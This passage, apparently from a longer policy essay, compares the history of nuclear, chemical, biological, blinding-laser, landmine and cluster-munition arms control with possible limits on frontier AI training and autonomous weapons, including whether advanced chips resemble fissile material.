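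Those six months passed without a new agreement. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August that Moscow had offered to keep the old limits but that Washington wanted a better treaty, with China in it. A source told the paper that the two countries were not talking and that Russia saw no point in further proposals. In September the Russian diplomat Gennady Gatilov told Izvestia that American plans to put weapons in orbit were a further risk to any talks. A few days later the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

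On 16 November, the US ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, said a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti. Three days later, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control negotiations. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) points out that Reagan and Gorbachev said the same in 1985. Putin conceded that the declaration set no ambitious goals.

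China has always refused to join the United States and Russia in three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller. SIPRI estimated it at about 600 warheads in 2025, compared with roughly 4,000 for each of the other two. A treaty with equal limits would either let China build thousands more or require the United States and Russia to give up most of theirs. No negotiations had begun by early December.

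The collapse of nuclear arms control is a bad sign for limits on AI, because the United States and Russia have given up restrictions that they know how to verify. A lack of technical tools is therefore not the only thing that keeps them from accepting limits.

### Whether AI meets the conditions

Four conditions recur in the successful agreements. Frontier AI training meets some of them, but the AI weapons and software that armies already use meet hardly any.

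| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Training frontier AI | Autonomous drones and targeting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared scare | Yes, after Cuba | Not yet | No |
| Rough parity | Between the superpowers from about 1970 | Partly: the US and Chinese models are close, but the United States has far more compute | Unclear, and many countries are involved |
| Countable objects | Yes: silos, submarines, bombers | Partly: large data centres, but not copies of models | Drones perhaps, but not their software |
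| Few producers | Yes | Yes for advanced chips and the best models | No |

The most obvious difference from the nuclear case is that no AI accident has yet frightened an American and a Chinese leader at the same time. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both spent days wondering whether they were about to destroy their own countries. The school strike in Minab was a horrible failure, but the victims were Iranian, and it gave Washington no reason to fear for its own survival. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the dangers of AI are harder to picture than those of the bomb, since many are still theoretical.

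Smaller agreements don't need every condition. The United States had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1963, yet they agreed that year on the hotline and the test ban, which did not change the balance of forces. The Non-Proliferation Treaty went further and made inequality part of international law. Parity mattered mainly for numerical limits, because a country that is behind does not want to freeze its position and one that is ahead does not want to give up its lead. China's refusal to join nuclear cuts is a current example, and Beijing could easily make the same objection to a cap on compute.

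A fifth difference, which Zaidi and Dafoe also list, may be the most important. Once a country can be sure of destroying any attacker in retaliation, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, so it can stop building them. Nobody has identified a similar point for AI. A state with excellent cyber defences would still want better ones if its rival's models kept improving, so it would always have a reason to exceed an agreed limit.

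### The case for treating chips like fissile material

Fissile material is the enriched uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. Barnard and colleagues thought control was feasible because nobody could make a bomb without starting from uranium. They wrote that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could be produced from clay or iron.

On one view, advanced chips are to AI what uranium is to nuclear weapons. A frontier training run needs thousands of them, and skilled staff alone cannot make up for a shortage. The supply of chips is even more concentrated than that of uranium. Many countries have uranium deposits, but one Taiwanese company makes most of the leading chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. Tracking new chips from the factory would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency's accounting for nuclear material.

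Chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect, because a hidden stock of chips falls behind newer models within a few years, whereas plutonium stays dangerous for thousands. A country that cheated by hoarding chips would have to keep replacing them.

### The case against

Physics fixes the amount of fissile material a bomb needs, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one. The number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability, by contrast, falls as methods improve. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were halving the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 16,000 chips to train would take 2,000 two years later, so a limit on chips that was strict when negotiators wrote it would soon be loose.

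A country that gives up its plutonium also gives up its bombs, because the plutonium is part of the bomb. Giving up the chips used to train an AI model would not eliminate the model, because its owner could still run copies elsewhere on far fewer chips.

Almost nobody outside the armed forces needs weapons-grade uranium, and instruments can sometimes detect the radiation it gives off. AI chips are harder to control because companies buy millions of them for ordinary business, and a crate of them looks like any other crate of electronics. A limit on advanced chips also would not cover the cheap processors that guide drones in Ukraine.

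These objections are strong, but they apply mostly to the comparison between chips and plutonium. Chips are more like centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Control over centrifuges can delay a country's first bomb by years, but it does not remove a bomb the country has already built. Limits on chips could likewise slow the training of new models, especially the largest ones, but they would not remove models that already exist. Governments that wanted to use chip limits to prevent a dangerous model would have to agree on them before anyone had trained it, and so probably before they had proof that it was dangerous.

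## What bans on other weapons show, with and without the great powers

Nuclear weapons are unusually powerful and hard to make, so their history may be a poor guide to drones and software. Governments have tried to ban many other weapons since 1899. The great powers joined some of these bans and refused others, so comparing the two groups may show how much their membership matters.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study for a Washington think tank, examines attempts to control weapons from the crossbow onwards and what they imply for military AI. It counts a ban as a success if it changed what states did, even if a few states broke it.

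| Ban | What it prohibits | United States, Russia, China | How well it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration on balloons, 1899 | Dropping explosives from balloons, for five years | All three joined | Most large powers stayed out of its 1907 renewal, and air raids on cities began in 1914 |
| Hague declaration on gas, 1899 | Shells whose only purpose is to spread asphyxiating gas | Russia and China | Collapsed in 1915 |
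| Hague declaration on bullets, 1899 | Bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body | Russia and China | Mostly held |
| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | Sinking a merchant ship before its crew is safe | United States and Soviet Union; apparently not China | Collapsed in the Second World War |
| Chemical weapons, 1925 and 1993 | Use in war; since 1993 also production and stockpiling | All three, though the United States joined the 1925 protocol only in 1975 | Mostly held; Iraq and Syria are the worst violators |
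| Biological weapons, 1972 | Development, production and stockpiling | All three, China from 1984 | The Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind people permanently | All three | Has held so far |
| Anti-personnel landmines, 1997 | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer | None | Held well among members until 2025 |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer | None | Held among members, but one has left |
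| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Possession, use, testing and threats of use | None | No nuclear-armed state has joined |

Great-power membership alone clearly does not make a ban work, since the submarine rules and the biological weapons treaty both had it.

### Why the gas ban held and the submarine rules failed

The 1899 gas declaration covered only projectiles. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the declaration did not cover canisters. Britain released gas from canisters a few months later, and both sides were soon firing it in artillery shells.

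The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned any use of gas in war, though many governments reserved the right to reply in kind. In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, but none made significant use of it in battle. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this restraint mainly to military experience and the clarity of the limit, rather than to the law. Commanders had learned that gas brought retaliation without deciding battles, and "no gas" was a limit that both sides could recognise. Japan did use gas against China, which had none with which to retaliate.

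Britain and Germany also tried at first to avoid bombing each other's cities, but they still bombed military targets, many of which were in or near towns. On 24 August 1940, several German crews got lost at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both sides soon abandoned their restraint.

The submarine rules had a different weakness, since obeying them meant giving up surprise, the submarine's main advantage. A submarine had to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, just as a surface warship did. But submarines have no room for passengers, and once they surface, a merchant ship can ram them, shoot at them or radio for help. Germany ordered its submarines to obey the rules on the day Britain declared war in 1939, then loosened the order within weeks. The United States had condemned German submarine warfare in the First World War,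 but it ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 added inspectors and a duty to destroy stockpiles. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Syria's government used gas against its own people both before and after joining the treaty, and the United States has accused Russia of using a choking agent in Ukraine. Even with inspectors, the ban has not stopped every member from using chemical weapons, but no government now openly relies on them.

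### The biological weapons treaty and the secret Soviet programme

In November 1969, President Nixon ended the American programme to make biological weapons. His government considered them unreliable in battle and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, and it feared that poorer states could copy them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then led the negotiations for the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

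The convention allows research on vaccines and other defences, and it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the great powers each have a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty but expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines, and hid much of the weapons work there. By most estimates, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, said one plant in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tons of anthrax in less than a year of war.

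In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists believed them for years. The United States suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention but could not prove it. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

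Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed and ordered an end to it. American and British experts visited some of the civilian sites, but Russia never let them into its main military laboratories. The US government still says that Russia has an offensive programme, which the Russian government denies.

Alibek also said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had in fact stopped making these weapons, but there were no inspectors to confirm this to Moscow. The lack of inspections therefore hid the Soviet violation and gave Soviet scientists a reason to think it was justified.

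In 1994 the treaty's members set up a group to negotiate a verification protocol. By the spring of 2001, its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. Under it, governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, accepted a limited number of short visits, and faced an investigation if another member accused them of a violation.

The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001. Its officials argued that inspectors could easily miss a weapons programme, because the same equipment can grow germs for vaccines or for weapons. They also said that visits would expose American biodefence work and drug companies' secrets. Several weeks later, the *New York Times* revealed secret biodefence projects, including a small germ factory that American experts had built from parts anyone could buy. In December, the United States proposed ending the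 group's mandate, and the members' conference broke up without an agreement.

Both American objections had some merit, but fixing one would have made the other worse, the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. But the alternative was no inspections, and members have never agreed on another protocol. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would develop an AI system to verify the treaty, but he gave few details.

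The treaty has still had some value. No government openly defends having biological weapons, and there is no good evidence that a great power has used them in war since 1975. But the treaty did not restrain the Soviet Union, the one great power that badly wanted these weapons.

### Why states gave up blinding lasers

By the early 1990s, armies were close to deploying lasers that could blind soldiers. A Chinese company offered one for sale in 1995, and the US Army was developing another that fitted on a rifle. The Pentagon at first resisted a ban because it feared losing the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs. It changed its policy in September 1995, and a month later the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a protocol banning blinding lasers.

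The protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers that briefly dazzle people, guide bombs or destroy sensors, even if these sometimes damage someone's eyes by accident. Scharre and Lamberth think the ban worked largely because it was so narrow. An army could still stop a soldier from aiming by dazzling or shooting him.

Horror at the weapon also played a part. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch campaigned against it, and governments could imagine the public reaction if hundreds of their own soldiers came home blind. Many people felt that blinding a soldier was worse than killing him, though Scharre and Lamberth admit that it is hard to explain why.

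This is an encouraging precedent for supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons, because the CCW banned the weapon before armies had widely deployed it and all three great powers eventually joined, although governments had little need for the weapon they gave up.

### What separates success from failure

Scharre and Lamberth ask whether states want a proposed ban and whether it could work. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and military value usually matters more. A ban is more likely to work if it clearly defines what is prohibited, armies can obey it in battle, rivals can see whether they do, and only a few states have to agree.

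These factors give quite different results for the two parts of the ICRC's proposed treaty, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict most others.

| Factor | Blinding lasers | Submarine attacks without warning | Autonomous weapons that target people | Other autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low | Very high | High and rising | High |
| Horror | High | High at first | Disputed | Lower |
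| Clear line | Yes | No | Fairly clear | No, the limits depend on the situation |
| Can armies obey it in battle? | Yes | Hardly | Yes, but at a cost | Sometimes not |
| Can rivals see a breach? | Usually | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| States that must agree | Few | A few naval powers | Many | Many |

The ban on targeting people resembles "no gas", because an army either breaks it or doesn't. The limits on time, area and surroundings are more like the submarine rules. If an officer may let a drone search a road for one hour and the enemy learns to hide for 61 minutes, the officer has a strong reason to allow two hours. An enemy could also move its infantry in civilian vans, much as Britain armed its merchant ships while claiming they were still civilian. These limits would probably be the first part of the treaty to fail in a major war.

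Even the simpler ban has enforcement problems that the gas ban did not. Gas leaves recognisable injuries, but a soldier's body does not show whether a person or software chose him as a target. Leaders could also keep gas in a few guarded depots, whereas thousands of small units have drones and might change the software themselves.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest banning something rivals can see, such as all small armed drones, whatever software they carry. That may have seemed possible in 2022, but Russia and Ukraine have since come to depend on these drones, and it is hard to imagine either giving them up.

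They also advise negotiators to define a new weapon by its purpose, because technical details go out of date. The CCW's experts instead chose a definition based on what a weapon can do. That may work better for software, because a government could easily misstate a drone's purpose.

Their most surprising finding is that an agreement's legal status has "little to no bearing on its success". Governments have broken treaties in war and kept informal understandings. In war, they hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will retaliate in kind. If this is right, supporters of a treaty may put too much weight on whether it is binding. But law can matter more in peacetime, when a treaty can require members to destroy stockpiles before a war tempts them to use the weapons.

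The framework explains old cases better than it predicts new ones. In 1914 nobody knew that gas would prove to be of little use, and Germany tried it partly because it feared France would use it first. Governments now face similar uncertainty about some uses of AI.

### The landmine treaty and the states outside it

The CCW at first regulated landmines rather than banning them. Its 1980 rules required armies to mark minefields or keep mines away from civilians, and many armies ignored them. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. Only 14 states supported a ban at the CCW's conference in 1995, and in 1996 the parties adopted stronger rules that still allowed anti-personnel mines.

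Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one separately. In October 1996, 75 states met in Ottawa, and 122 signed a treaty there in December 1997. Its members have since destroyed more than 53 million mines.

The Mine Ban Treaty could not stop non-members from laying mines, and Russia and Myanmar have used them extensively, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). American conduct is the best evidence that the treaty influenced states outside it. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that for about 25 years the United States used anti-personnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, made no new ones, and gave none to other countries. It also paid more than any other country to clear mines.

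However, some of this restraint began before the treaty. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992. UNODA's *Siem Reap Angkor* (2025), which collects the positions of states that have not joined, records similar moves elsewhere. Egypt says it stopped producing and exporting the mines in the 1980s, Israel suspended exports in 1994, South Korea did so in 1995, and China introduced a partial trade ban in 1996. The campaign for a treaty may have encouraged some of these decisions, but the treaty itself could at most have helped keep them in place.

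The United States also had little need for mines in most of its wars during those years. When Ukraine needed them in late 2024, President Biden sent some. On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the geographical limits on American use and let commanders decide where to deploy mines that deactivate themselves. The treaty seems to have put political pressure on Washington to avoid mines, but not enough to hold it back once they looked useful again.

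The older ban on expanding bullets has had a similar influence. The United States never joined it, and American police use these bullets every day, but its armed forces generally avoid them except in operations such as hostage rescues. Here too, an army gives up fairly little by obeying the rule.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Five members of the landmine treaty decided to leave after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also planned to start making mines again.

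The treaty does not let a member withdraw during a war, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension either, but they had no way to stop Ukraine. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that researchers found Ukraine had been using mines.

The report also counts 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and leftover explosives in 2025, about twice the 2013 figure. This doesn't prove that the ban has failed. Myanmar, which never joined, had the most casualties, and Syria, also a non-member, came second as families returned to areas where fighting had ended.

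The mine ban treaty still has 162 members, including Lebanon, which joined recently. But all five countries that left are on or near Russia's borders, and Russia had never accepted the ban. They wanted mines back because war, which had seemed unlikely when they gave them up, now seemed possible. A treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia did not join would put its neighbours in the same position, and drones matter far more in the war in Ukraine than mines did to these countries in the 1990s.

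### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition releases many small bombs over a wide area, and some fail to explode. In the Kosovo war of 1999, American and British aircraft dropped about 380,000 of them. Even if only 5 per cent of these small bombs failed, about 19,000 would have remained on the ground, where farmers and children could find them.

In 2008, 94 states signed a treaty banning cluster munitions, again without the United States, Russia or China. Members promise never to use them "under any circumstances", but the treaty's definition leaves out some advanced weapons with fewer than ten small bombs, each of which finds its own target and can destroy itself. Australia insisted on this exception to keep an anti-tank shell. Negotiators could take the same approach to autonomous weapons, with a plain ban on targeting people and a definition that leaves out missile defences.

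As of 2022, Scharre and Lamberth found no case of a member of the cluster munitions treaty using the weapons. The treaty also affected the United States for a time. Weeks after diplomats agreed on the text, the Pentagon promised that from 2019 it would use only cluster munitions with a failure rate of 1 per cent or less. In 2016 the last American manufacturer, Textron, ended production, saying politics had made sales harder to approve. But the Pentagon dropped the 2019 deadline in 2017, and in 2023 the United States sent older cluster munitions to Ukraine.

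In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) counted 124 members in September 2026 but reported rising civilian casualties. As with mines, the treaty discouraged an outside power from using or selling the weapon but did not make it give the weapon up.

### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has had the least influence of these treaties on states outside it. After years of deadlock in other forums, the UN General Assembly called a conference at which no state could veto the result. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The treaty took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined.

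The members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had no nuclear weapons to destroy, and nearly all had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to acquire any. The United States, Britain and France declared at once that they would never join. All nuclear-armed states have continued to modernise their arsenals. Some investors have stopped buying shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, but there is no sign that the ban has changed any government's nuclear policy.

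The military value of nuclear weapons explains much of the difference from landmines, but America's allies also treated the two bans differently. Most NATO members joined the landmine treaty, so American commanders had to plan joint operations with armies that could not help them lay mines. No NATO member has joined the nuclear ban, because the alliance relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence. A treaty without the great powers seems to influence them mainly through their allies, suppliers and customers.

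### Whether to take autonomous weapons out of the CCW

The November 2026 conference left open whether the CCW's instrument on autonomous weapons would be binding. Løvold afterwards quoted the political theorist Elke Schwarz, who thinks the outcome "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework". Willing governments could hold their own conference, as they did for landmines, or ask the General Assembly to call one, as it did for nuclear weapons.

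The first argument for going ahead without the great powers is time. The landmine treaty took 14 months from the first Ottawa meeting to signature, while the CCW could spend two years on a draft that any one party can then reject. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned just before the November conference that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Armies are also buying more autonomous weapons every year, and will be harder to persuade once their war plans depend on these weapons.

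A separate treaty could also be stronger, because the countries drafting it would not have to weaken it for Russia or the United States. Those two countries could still be bound by other rules. The United States, Russia, China and India all stayed out of the landmine ban but agreed to the CCW's weaker rules on mines.

States that refuse a treaty sometimes join it later. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by a large majority. China abstained, but joined in 2020. But the treaty only regulates sales, so it restricts China much less than a ban would.

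The case for waiting is that a separate treaty would probably leave out the main producers. Egypt has argued this about landmines for years. It told the General Assembly that the landmine ban's weaknesses had kept out the biggest producers, and that this showed the value of negotiating disarmament treaties within the UN. Egypt had its own reasons to stay out, including a wish to use mines on its borders, but it was right that the biggest producers had not joined.

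Autonomous weapons are also harder to ban than mines. Many of the states that signed in Ottawa had large stocks they did not expect to use, whereas armies now see autonomy as a way to keep drones working under jamming. If the most committed governments left the CCW, Russia and the United States could more easily let the drafting there fail. Waiting until 2028 would preserve a small chance of a text that all three great powers accept.

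Governments could help to draft the CCW's instrument while agreeing among themselves on a separate text, and set a date for switching to it if the talks stall. The landmine campaigners did something similar when they met sympathetic governments on the sidelines of the CCW's conference. Working on both texts would lose less time than waiting, but it might also convince Russia that the CCW talks no longer matter.

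The number of supporters is a poor guide to whether a separate treaty would work. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* lists more states than signed the cluster munitions treaty, but 122 states voted for the nuclear ban and it has had little effect. Support from close American allies and major arms exporters matters more. If Germany, France, Britain and South Korea joined, American companies would lose customers for the banned weapons, and American commanders would have to plan around their allies' limits. But so far France and Germany have preferred to seek consensus.

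A ban limited to weapons that target people would be easier for these allies to accept than the full set of restrictions, and easier for armies to follow in war. Ukraine, Poland and South Korea would still be among the hardest to persuade, because they face heavily armed neighbours that would probably stay outside the treaty.
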